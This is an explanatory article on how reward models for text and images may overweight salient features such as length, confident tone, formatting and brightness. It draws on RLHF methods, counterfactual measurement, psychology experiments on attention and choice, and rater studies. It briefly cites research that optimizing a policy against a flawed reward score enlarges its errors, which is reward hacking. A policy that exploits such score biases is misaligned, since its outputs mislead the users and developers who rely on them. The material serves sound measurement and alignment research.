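# Salience bias in learned reward models for text and images

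## What a reward model is and what it means to overweight a feature

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI output a single score, meant to predict whether a person would prefer that output to an alternative. Developers need these scores because training a chatbot or an image generator produces far more outputs than people could review. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions and collect people's comparisons of its outputs. They fit a reward model to those comparisons, then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls reward models proxy objectives because their scores stand in for preferences that are hard to specify directly.

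Salience is the degree to which a feature stands out, regardless of its value for the judgement being made. People can notice that an answer is long or confident, or that a picture is bright or shows an attractive face, before they evaluate the content, and these noticeable features can influence their judgement. The main questions are whether reward models give salient features more influence on the score than they deserve, whether any such tendency resembles the human one, and how it changes once developers optimize a policy against the score. Answering them requires distinguishing between whether people like a feature, whether raters overweight it, and whether the reward model weights it more than the raters did.

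### From comparisons to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs: two outputs for the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. To turn such marks into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

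The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1 because only the difference matters, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

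During training, the reward model scores both outputs in a pair, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of chosen outputs relative to those of rejected ones.

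The loss does not account for why a rater chose an answer. Choosing an answer because it is correct produces the same data as choosing it because it sounds confident. If longer answers win 60% of comparisons, a reward model can lower its loss by scoring longer answers slightly higher, whatever made them win.

### Reward models for text and for images

The standard text reward model is an existing language model with an added scoring head, a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number. The model takes in the prompt and the answer together. A generative judge is a language model that takes in the prompt and two answers and writes a verdict, often after some written reasoning. Some judges are ordinary chat models with a suitable prompt, and others are trained for the task. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes scoring-head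 models as efficient but giving no reason why one answer wins, and judges without special training as prone to stylistic shortcuts. Developers know about this problem, and the widely used judge prompt that Lambert reprints includes an instruction to disregard length.

It is not settled which kind predicts preferences better. Lambert reports that generative judges tend to score lower on reward model benchmarks. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds from the same small language model on the same preference data and found that the generative one ranked answers clearly better. Most of that advantage disappeared when they converted its verdicts into numerical rewards for reinforcement learning.

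Image reward models have to take in a picture and a prompt at once. Many build on CLIP, a model with one encoder for images and one for text, which map both into the same space of vectors so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. Four image reward models recur in the research:

- PickScore, from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, multiplies CLIP's text vector by its image vector to get a score; the training data are more than 500,000 choices by users of a web app who were judging images for their own prompts.
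- ImageReward, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, uses BLIP, another image-and-text model, and 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators.
- HPSv2, from Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, is a version of CLIP with further training on 798,000 choices by paid annotators without special training in art.
- HPSv3, from Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, replaces CLIP with a larger vision-language model, learns from 1.17 million comparisons, and predicts a range for each score instead of a single value, to allow for disagreement among annotators.

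None of these predicts preference very closely. On held-out choices from the web app, Kirstain and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70.5% for PickScore, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing. The scoring gives half credit for some ties. Much of what decides a user's choice is therefore hidden from both models and other people.

### How developers use the scores

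The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues show images that ImageReward selected this way from 64 candidates. The method leaves the policy unchanged but uses compute to generate n − 1 outputs that are then discarded.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty of strength β to discourage the policy from moving away from its starting model. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the policy generates a group of outputs for one prompt, and each output's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A generative judge doesn't produce a score, so developers often use instead the probability it assigns to the output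 beating a reference output.

A third route is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with a simple classification loss and needs neither reinforcement learning nor a separate reward model (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). In practice, however, researchers often use a reward model to produce the pairs. In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied inpainting, the task of filling in a masked part of an image. They generated several candidates for each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They then labelled the highest-scoring candidate as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as dispreferred, so any bias in the reward model carries over into the preference data.

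Image generators can also be trained against a reward model more directly. Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise in steps, and every stage from generator to picture to score is differentiable. Xu and colleagues use this in ReFL, which sends gradients from the score back through the reward model into a late denoising step. Training then adjusts the generator toward the small changes to the picture that would raise the score fastest.

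Each of these methods makes whatever raises the score more common in what users see. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that strong optimization can enlarge a small error in the score.

### The weight a feature deserves, gets from raters, and gets from the model

A reward model overweights a feature when the feature influences the score more than it should. The deserved weight is the influence the feature would have on a careful judge with time to check the content against the prompt. The rater weight is its influence on the people who labelled the preference pairs, and the model weight is its influence on the reward model's score.

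The Bradley-Terry formula puts all three weights in the same unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers are equally good but one is longer. A careful judge has no preference, so the extra length deserves a weight of 0. Raters pick the longer answer 55% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.2. The reward model scores the longer answer 1.0 higher, which would correspond to 73% of raters picking it. The raters have overweighted length by 0.2, and the reward model has added another 0.8. Better raters would correct the first error but might not change the second.

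A feature can be informative and still get too much weight. Suppose someone asks about the health benefits of exercise. An answer that covers five benefits will usually be longer than one that covers two, so length is a fair clue to coverage. But an answer can also be longer because it restates the same two benefits in heavier prose. A reward model that scores this answer higher for its extra words is overweighting length, because the content already shows that the answer covers only two benefits.

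The deserved weight is harder to pin down for images, because an image is partly meant to look good. Wu and colleagues accept both visual attractiveness and fit to the prompt as grounds for a rater's choice, and they note that the two can conflict. For example, a prompt might ask for a fishing harbour in fog. One picture is grey, with the boats half hidden, and the other has a blazing sunrise and crisp detail. People often prefer vivid colour, and a viewer may reasonably give it some credit, but here it contradicts the request, so a score that ranks the sunrise first gives colour too much weight. Kirstain and colleagues saw something similar in PickScore, which often chose more pleasing images than unmodified CLIP did, though these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that HPSv2 favours bright, vivid and intricate images while PickScore tends to favour the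 opposite, so at least one of the two must depart from the deserved weight for those images.

### Why correlation is not enough

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows why comparing the average scores of long and short answers, which it calls the naive method, is a misleading test of whether a reward model favors length. Long answers may also contain more facts or fewer errors, and the difference in average score combines the effects of all of these, so scores can correlate strongly with length even if the reward model is not sensitive to length at all.

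Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem. Each pair consists of two versions of one output that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature, so a difference in score must come from that feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built such pairs for five features of text, including length, jargon and list formatting, and had people judge the same pairs. Their paper, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reports a skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the feature. The reward models' skew rate for list formatting was 89.5%, but people liked the lists too. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features. A high skew rate alone therefore does not show that a model overweights a feature.

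Even comparing skew rates with human rates requires care, because a skew rate records the direction of a score difference but not its size. The raters in the earlier example pick the longer answer 55% of the time. A reward model that gave length exactly the same weight as they do would score the longer answer 0.2 higher in every pair, so its skew rate would be 100%. A majority vote among three such raters, voting independently, would favour the longer answer in about 57% of pairs. The model's rate is much higher even though it doesn't exaggerate the raters' preference. Evidence that a reward model exaggerates a feature is stronger when it includes the size of the score difference.

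### Rewriting twice

Writing thousands of counterfactual pairs by hand is impractical, so researchers have a language model do the rewriting, but the model also changes features it should leave alone. In a sample pair for length from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer names three benefits of exercise. The long one also mentions jogging, thirty minutes a day and cortisol, so a reader who prefers it may be responding to the added detail rather than the length.

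Reber and colleagues designed RATE, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, to cancel such side effects. Given an answer that has the feature, a language model rewrites it to remove only that feature, then rewrites the result to put the feature back. The researchers discard the original and compare the scores of the two rewrites. If the answer lacks the feature, the language model adds it first and then removes it. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so any other changes it tends to make should appear in both.

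The researchers tested the estimates on a feature that should not affect the score: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did. One of these, beginning "It wsa great", scored −7.6. The rewriter made it begin with a consonant but also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel and kept the corrected spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with the first rewrite, which suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and gives the correct answer, zero. Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

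The proof that RATE works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the feature under test. Spelling corrections plausibly satisfy both assumptions. Length is harder, because a rewriter may drop facts when it shortens a text and invent them when it lengthens one, so the side effects differ by direction. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, so someone has to read the rewrites and judge. For several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates of the effect of length than RATE did, and the researchers suggest that much of the reported length bias may be an artefact of naive measurement.

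Later work controls the edits more carefully. *RewardExplainer* (2026) locates the passage that carries a feature before adding or removing that feature, and uses two language models to grade how well each edit preserves the rest of the text. *DynaCF* (2026) strips formatting, padding or tone from the preferred answer, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and records how much the gap between their scores changes and whether the ranking flips. These tests check whether the score responds to features that should not affect it, so a reward model that gave every answer the same score would pass. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) therefore also tests whether the score falls when a correct final answer to a mathematics problem is changed to a wrong one.

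## How salience biases human choices and judgements

Psychologists test people for salience bias much as researchers test reward models. They change one feature of an option but not the option's value, then check whether people choose differently. Most of the careful experiments use pictures of snacks and usually vary their brightness. The evidence on text is older and less exact, and comes mainly from research on persuasion.

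### What makes something stand out

According to *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2022), people see about one percent of their visual field sharply. The eyes compensate by jumping to a new spot three to six times a second and resting there for 100 to 400 milliseconds, a pause called a fixation. Where they land depends partly on what the person is looking for and partly on perceptual salience, which is contrast with the surroundings. For example, a red buoy stands out in a grey harbour but not among other red buoys.

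According to Itti and Koch (2000), in *A saliency-based search mechanism for overt and covert shifts of visual attention*, most models of visual search rely on a saliency map, which records how conspicuous each part of a scene is. The best-known version comes from Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*. It works as follows:

1. The program splits the image into channels for intensity, colour (red against green, blue against yellow) and the orientation of edges at four angles.
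2. Within each channel it makes copies of the image at coarser and coarser resolution, then subtracts coarse copies from fine ones. A patch that matches its surroundings comes out near zero, and a patch that differs from them gets a high value. This produces 42 feature maps.
3. It rescales each map so that the highest peak has the same value, M, and then multiplies the whole map by (M − m)², where m is the average height of the other peaks.
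4. It adds up the maps within each channel, repeats the rescaling, and averages the three channels into one saliency map.
5. The highest point on the map wins the competition for attention. The program then suppresses that point, so attention moves to the next highest.

The third step favours the odd one out. Suppose M is 10. In the colour map of the harbour, the red buoy produces the only strong peak and the others average 2, so the program multiplies the map by 64. In the orientation map, masts and ropes produce strong peaks everywhere, averaging 9, so the program multiplies that map by 1. Colour dominates the result, and attention goes to the buoy first.

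The calculation uses only the image, so it gives the same answer whether the viewer wants to count the boats or check the picture against a prompt. Viewers with a goal can override salience, but visual features still strongly affect where they look. Orquin, Lahm and Stojić (2021) pooled 122 effect sizes from studies of eye movements during decisions. They found that visual factors as a group, including salience, position and size, guided attention at least as strongly as cognitive factors such as preferences.

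### How looking can turn into choosing

Drawing someone's eye to a snack doesn't by itself make them want it. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed a link between the two, the attentional drift-diffusion model. In this model a running total of evidence starts at zero and changes every millisecond. The person chooses the left item when the total reaches +1 and the right item when it reaches −1. While the person looks at one item, the total moves towards that item's barrier at an average rate of

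d(v_seen − θ·v_unseen).

v_seen is the value of the item the person is looking at, v_unseen is the value of the other item, and d sets how fast the total changes. The parameter θ lies between 0 and 1 and discounts the item the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, where the person looks makes no difference. Random noise pushes the total up or down at every step, so the same person can choose differently on two occasions.

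To estimate θ, the researchers had 39 people rate 70 foods and then make 100 choices between pairs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The best fit for the group was θ = 0.3 and d = 0.0002 per millisecond. This θ means that people gave the item they weren't looking at only 30% of its value. Individuals varied a lot, and the average θ was 0.52 when the researchers fitted each person separately.

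Suppose someone values both items at 7. While they look at the left one, the total moves left by 0.0002 × (7 − 0.3 × 7), or 0.00098, per millisecond. They look left for 500 milliseconds, right for 300, and left again for 500. The three looks contribute +0.49, −0.294 and +0.49, so the total reaches 0.686, more than two-thirds of the way to choosing the left item, although the person values both equally. Noise would typically move the total by about 0.7 over the same period, so they could still choose the right item. With equal looking time, the expected total would be zero.

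For two equally valued items, the expected lead simplifies to d × v × (1 − θ) × (extra looking time). Extra looking therefore matters more when both items are attractive than when both are mediocre. This prediction has since been a problem for the model.

Krajbich and colleagues found that people tended to choose the item they had looked at last and the item they had looked at longest, even after accounting for how they had rated the items. People who habitually looked left first also chose the left item more often. Their first look was no more likely to land on the item they had rated higher, which made it less plausible that people were simply looking at what they already preferred.

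In *Simultaneous modeling of visual saliency and value computation improves predictions*, Towal, Mormann and Koch (2013) had participants pick one food from a crowded display by looking at it. They compared models in which salience alone, value alone, or a mixture of the two determined where people looked. Mixtures did significantly better, with salience weighted at one-third and value at two-thirds. The choice depended on value, so salience affected it only by changing what people looked at. If that is right, someone can judge the options correctly and still pick a worse one because it is more conspicuous.

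### Changing the brightness

Dai, Cone and Moher (2020), in *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences*, directly measured the effect of brightness on food choices. Fifty people online rated the taste of 32 foods, half healthy and half junk food. Each person then made 200 choices between a healthy and an unhealthy food whose ratings differed by one point on a five-point scale. On half the trials, the researchers raised the brightness of one photograph from 30% to 100% and left everything around it dim.

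People chose the healthy food in 53% of trials when its photograph was the brighter one, 50% when neither was brighter, and 47% when the unhealthy food's was. A photograph's brightness is unrelated to how the food tastes, so by the participants' own standard it should have had no weight, and the whole shift was overweighting. But the shift was small compared with the effect of taste, since people chose the healthy food in 71% of trials when they had rated it one point tastier. In the score units of the Bradley-Terry formula, a point of taste raised a food's score by about 0.9 and extra brightness raised it by about 0.12.

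These choices were hypothetical, so Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 31 students who knew they would receive one of the foods they chose. The figures were 61%, 58% and 55%, although the last two did not differ significantly. A third, preregistered experiment with 226 people gave 57%, 51% and 46%.

*Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2011) found much larger effects when people had very little time. Seven hungry participants ranked 15 snacks and then made 1,050 choices each. The researchers dimmed everything on the screen except one snack to 65% of full brightness. The snacks appeared for 70 to 500 milliseconds, then a pattern covered them and the participant looked towards the preferred one.

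Brightness had more influence than preference when the snacks appeared for less than 200 milliseconds. Preference had more influence at longer durations, but brightness still had a measurable effect at 500 milliseconds. When participants had no strong preference between the two snacks, they picked the brighter but less-liked one at least 40% of the time. When they had a strong preference, they chose their preferred snack more than 70% of the time from 300 milliseconds onwards, even if it was the dim one.

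In a second experiment, five participants also had to keep a running count in their heads. The brightness effect lasted longer, and preference clearly outweighed brightness only when the snacks stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. When the same five people answered with a key press instead of an eye movement, preference did so at one second. Vision studies often run many trials on a few people, which gives precise estimates for each person but is a weak basis for estimating the size of the effect in the population.

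### Does more time remove the effect?

More time clearly reduces the bias within the first second or so, but the evidence beyond that is mixed. Dai and colleagues also gave one group a mental counting task and another a deadline of 1.5 seconds, and neither changed the size of the brightness effect. The two papers may cover different ranges of decision time. People in Dai's deadline group took about 0.7 seconds to answer and those in the control group about 1.5 seconds, so almost none of them decided as fast as the participants who saw the snacks for a tenth of a second. A small effect remained even when people could take as long as they liked.

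Salience can have almost no effect on choices when the value of each option is clear and there is enough time to view them. Wu, Chen and Cai (2022), in *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice*, trained two monkeys to choose between sets of squares, where each square stood for a fixed amount of water. The monkeys saw the squares for one to two seconds before choosing. Making one set much brighter influenced their choices about as much as increasing its water by 2%. However, the monkeys were highly trained and were counting squares, which is much easier than comparing two essays or two pictures.

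Choosing the conspicuous item isn't always a mistake. After a tenth of a second, a person may have recognized a bright snack but not a dim one, and picking the one they are sure about can be sensible. Ticehurst, summarizing research by Christof Koch, Pietro Perona and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology, reports that people combined value and salience in a way consistent with an ideal Bayesian observer, a hypothetical judge who makes the best use of uncertain information. It is more reasonable to call the effect a bias when people have had time to see both options properly.

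### Does attention cause the choice or follow it?

The attentional model assumes that looking at an item makes people more likely to choose it. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020) asked 31 hungry participants to pick the snack they wanted to eat in some blocks and the one they wanted to avoid in others. Participants looked longer at the better snack when choosing what to eat and at the worse snack when choosing what to avoid. A second group of 32 compared circles filled with dots. They looked longer at the fuller circle when the task was to find more dots and at the emptier one when the task was to find fewer.

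Sepulveda and colleagues found that people looked longer at the snacks they were about to reject. The pattern held when they left out the last two fixations of each trial, so it wasn't just a glance at the chosen item before pressing the button. This suggests that looking at something doesn't simply make it seem more valuable. They conclude that attention strengthens whatever evidence the task calls for.

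*Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the original model, which Krajbich helped create. The model's formula predicts that looking matters more when both items are attractive, so the item a person looks at last should predict the choice better when both snacks have high ratings. It didn't in four sets of food-choice data, including the original one. The model also implies that people who choose the snack they had rated lower should have spent especially long looking at it, but they hadn't.

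The researchers then tried an alternative model in which attention does not influence the choice. The person decides first, then looks at the chosen item and presses the key a moment later. This model reproduced the tendency to choose the last item looked at, but the length of the first look predicted the choice better in the real data than in the simulation. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that eye movements before a choice probably reflect both the process of deciding and what happens after the decision is made.

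Experiments that control attention better show how much of the link between attention and choice is causal. *A Meta-Analysis On the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2020) covers 18 published and unpublished articles on this question. Zylberberg and colleagues report from a later version of that analysis that such experiments typically move choices by only two to four percentage points from an even split. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices* (Bault and Rusconi, 2020) cites somewhat larger effects, of 6 to 11%, when people see one item for 900 milliseconds and the other for 300. Both effects are smaller than one would expect from a model that discounts the value of the unseen item by 70%.

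Attention can have a small effect on choice without any difference in salience. In *Increased Preference and Value of Consumer Products by Attentional Selection* (Makarina, Hübner and Florack, 2019), students searched for either sweet or savoury snacks. They later chose between snacks they had searched for and similar ones they had ignored, and picked the ones they had searched for in 55.2% of trials. Each snack was a target for half the students and a distractor for the rest, so differences in appearance could not explain the result.

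In the brightness experiments, the researchers chose at random which snack to brighten, so the brightness must have caused the shift in choices. The dispute over eye movements doesn't undermine this result, though it is still uncertain how brightness caused the shift.

Attentional bias also depends on whether people can see both options at once. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* (Eum, Dolbier and Rangel, 2023) compared choices with both snacks visible to choices in which each snack appeared only while the person looked at its place on the screen. Hiding the other snack roughly doubled the attentional bias in 50 participants, though they chose the better snack about equally often in both conditions. Comparing two long answers resembles the hidden-snack condition, since nobody can read both at once. Attention might therefore matter more for text than for pictures,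 but the experiment tested only snacks, and its estimates rely on the same disputed model.

### Long messages and confident speakers

A rough counterpart for text in persuasion research is the message-length heuristic, the rule of thumb that a longer message must have a stronger case behind it. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students a message arguing that their university should require a final examination before graduation. The message contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Some students believed the change would affect them, and others believed it would come years after they had left.

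Students with nothing at stake agreed more with nine arguments than with three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to take the examination paid more attention to the content of the arguments. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three strong ones did, but nine weak arguments persuaded them less than three weak ones.

Comparing nine arguments with three doesn't isolate the effect of length, because nine arguments contain more content. Wendy Wood, Carl Kallgren and Rebecca Preisler came closer to isolating it in 1985 by using more words to make the same arguments about environmental protection. The longer version was more persuasive to students who could recall little about the subject. Students who knew more responded mainly to the quality of the arguments.

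The broader theory behind these experiments has a mixed replication record. It holds that people respond to the quality of arguments when they are willing and able to think about them, and to surface cues when they aren't. Many Labs 3, a large replication project published in 2016, tested the theory's prediction that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking, and did not find the effect. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu found it the following year with a revised procedure. Neither study tested message length, so both provide only indirect evidence about the length heuristic.

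The confidence heuristic is the tendency to treat a confident speaker as a knowledgeable one. In experiments from 2004, Paul Price and Eric Stone showed people the forecasts of two financial advisers who were right equally often about whether shares would rise. One adviser gave more extreme probabilities than the record justified. Many participants preferred that adviser and took the extra confidence as a sign of knowledge.

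The preference for confident sources has limits. In 2007 Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that mock jurors trusted a confident witness more until they learned of a mistake. A witness who had been sure about the mistaken detail then lost more credibility than one who had expressed doubt. In 2018 Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested the effect of an adviser's confidence separately from the effect of uncertainty in the advice. People preferred confident advisers, but they did not dislike advice just because it gave a probability instead of a definite answer. An answer could therefore state uncertainty precisely without necessarily putting readers off.

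Like length, confidence can be useful information. People who know a subject often sound more confident, and a listener who can't check a claim has little else to judge it by. It is a mistake to keep relying on confidence when better evidence is available.

### Halo effects and ease of processing

People may favour a conspicuous option for reasons other than salience. One is the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's judgement of other qualities. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students an interview with a lecturer who had a foreign accent. Students who saw him behave warmly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw him behave coldly found all three irritating. The students did not realize that their liking for him had influenced these judgements.

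Asking for separate ratings of each quality can help distinguish the halo effect from overweighting. Suppose people prefer a picture that has an attractive face but leaves out half of what the prompt asked for. If they rate it as following the prompt well, the face has changed their judgement of how well it does so. If they say it follows the prompt badly but still choose it, they are giving the face a lot of weight in the overall decision. In a similar case, Dai and colleagues could not tell whether a brighter photograph of a snack made people expect it to taste better.

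The other rival explanation is ease of processing, or fluency. People tend to judge easily processed information as more likely to be true or good. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements, such as that a certain town was in Chile, in colours that were easy or harder to read against the background. People were somewhat more likely to judge the easy-to-read statements true. High contrast makes words both more noticeable and easier to read, so salience and fluency predict the same result here. Dai and colleagues, who did not track eye movements, acknowledge that people may have processed the bright snacks faster.

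Salience and fluency predict different choices when the conspicuous item is harder to read. Milosavljevic and colleagues point out that attention responds to contrast rather than brightness, so a dark package stands out on a shelf of bright ones. If the dark package's label were hard to read, salience would better explain shoppers favouring it, and fluency would better explain them avoiding it.

In text, length and fluency (ease of reading) often have opposite effects on readers' judgements. Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that replacing simple words in an essay with longer ones made readers think the author less intelligent. A padded answer full of long words may impress readers by its length but also put them off because it is tiring to read. Readers may prefer an answer with well-spaced headings and lists because it is easier to read, which is a real benefit and not necessarily a bias.

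### How far the comparison with text holds

Length and confident tone are salient only by analogy with perceptual salience. Length is partly visual, because a rater can see that one block of text is bigger than another before reading them. But a saliency map measures contrast, and a long block of ordinary grey text may have very little. Tone isn't visible, and a rater has to read at least a few sentences to notice it.

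*Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) extends the idea of salience from vision to economic choice. In its theory, an attribute such as price or quality becomes salient when it differs from its average level among the available options, and consumers then give it too much weight. By that definition, length is salient when one answer is three times as long as the other, but not when both are similarly long. The analogy between choosing goods and judging answers is therefore reasonable, but the theory describes consumer goods and doesn't establish that people judge answers the same way.

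The analogy is most useful for making predictions about raters. If it holds, they should rely more on length and tone when they are hurried, when they know little about the subject, and when the two answers are close in quality. Researchers can test each prediction by changing one feature at a time, as in the snack experiments. The analogy does not justify assuming that the effect is the same size in raters, or that eye movements explain why someone prefers a long answer.

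Pictures are closer to the original experiments in that colour and brightness are perceptual features. But the brightness of a generated image is part of what the rater is judging, whereas the brightness of a snack photograph is irrelevant to the snack.

The analogy is weakest for the reward model. The component of language models called attention combines information from different parts of the input and has little in common with human attention. A reward model with a scoring head has no time pressure, and it scores each output without seeing the alternative. Any credit it gives an answer for length is therefore the same whatever the length of the competing answer. For a person, the same length might stand out next to a short answer and go unnoticed next to an equally long one. If such a model overweights length, the cause must lie in the comparisons it learned from or in how it learned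 from them.

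## What human raters favour when they compare AI outputs

If raters overweight a feature, the error is in the preference data before anyone trains a reward model. To show that raters overweight it, researchers need a standard other than the raters' own preferences. For text, the clearest standard is factual accuracy, since a rater who overlooks an error because the answer sounds confident has made a mistake, whatever their taste in prose.

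### Assertive answers hide errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in different tones. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Other groups rated overall quality and assertiveness. The researchers then checked 300 outputs themselves, and the two sets of factual error rates looked like this:

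| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough because they come from about 60 outputs per tone, and the researchers acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

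As well as changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the researchers left refusals out of these figures. The remaining cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. But this doesn't explain why crowdworkers missed so many of the errors in the assertive outputs.

Technical language did not have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported similar error rates for outputs with simple wording (5.1%) and complex wording (4.4%), and the researchers found somewhat fewer errors in the complex outputs.

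Assertive outputs received slightly higher quality ratings than the baseline, and cautious ones received the lowest. Across outputs, assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers changed the tone deliberately and the ratings changed with it, which suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because good answers strike people as assertive.

Hosking and colleagues also found what looks like a halo effect. When they paired a prompt with an answer to a different prompt, crowdworkers correctly marked the answer as irrelevant but also marked it as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer's facts less true. In a separate analysis of overall quality scores, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal did.

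### Longer explanations make people more confident

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested length and tone together. Participants saw a question and a language model's answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. In the main experiment, with 179 people, each answer was worded as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones.

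People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a participant rated a random correct answer as more likely to be right than a random wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference well within what chance could produce.

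A long explanation usually gives more reasons than a short one, so the experiment doesn't isolate word count. But if the added reasons don't help people spot wrong answers, they don't justify the extra confidence. Judged by accuracy, people gave the longer explanations too much weight.

The model's stated certainty also had a strong effect, but relying on it isn't always a mistake. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "not sure" attached to answers the model had assigned a low probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

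*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

In both studies, people judged one answer at a time and stated how confident they were. But reward models usually learn from choices between two answers, and the largest public source of evidence on such choices is a leaderboard.

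### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where users enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model a strength β in place of the score r. In August 2024 they added a correction for style, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

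P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z), where z is a rescaled version of (length_A − length_B)/(length_A + length_B).

Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficient γ together, so each model's strength is adjusted for the length of its answers. LMSYS treated the number of lists, headers and bold passages the same way.

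In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. These are the coefficients for length and formatting:

| Feature | Length and formatting | Formatting only | With tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

Length affects raters' choices far more than formatting does. If two models are equally strong and one answer is longer by one unit of the rescaled measure, the longer answer should win about 56% of the time. An answer that is one unit higher on the measure for lists should win just under 51% of the time.

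These effects were large enough to reorder the leaderboard. After the correction for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. The top two models kept their places.

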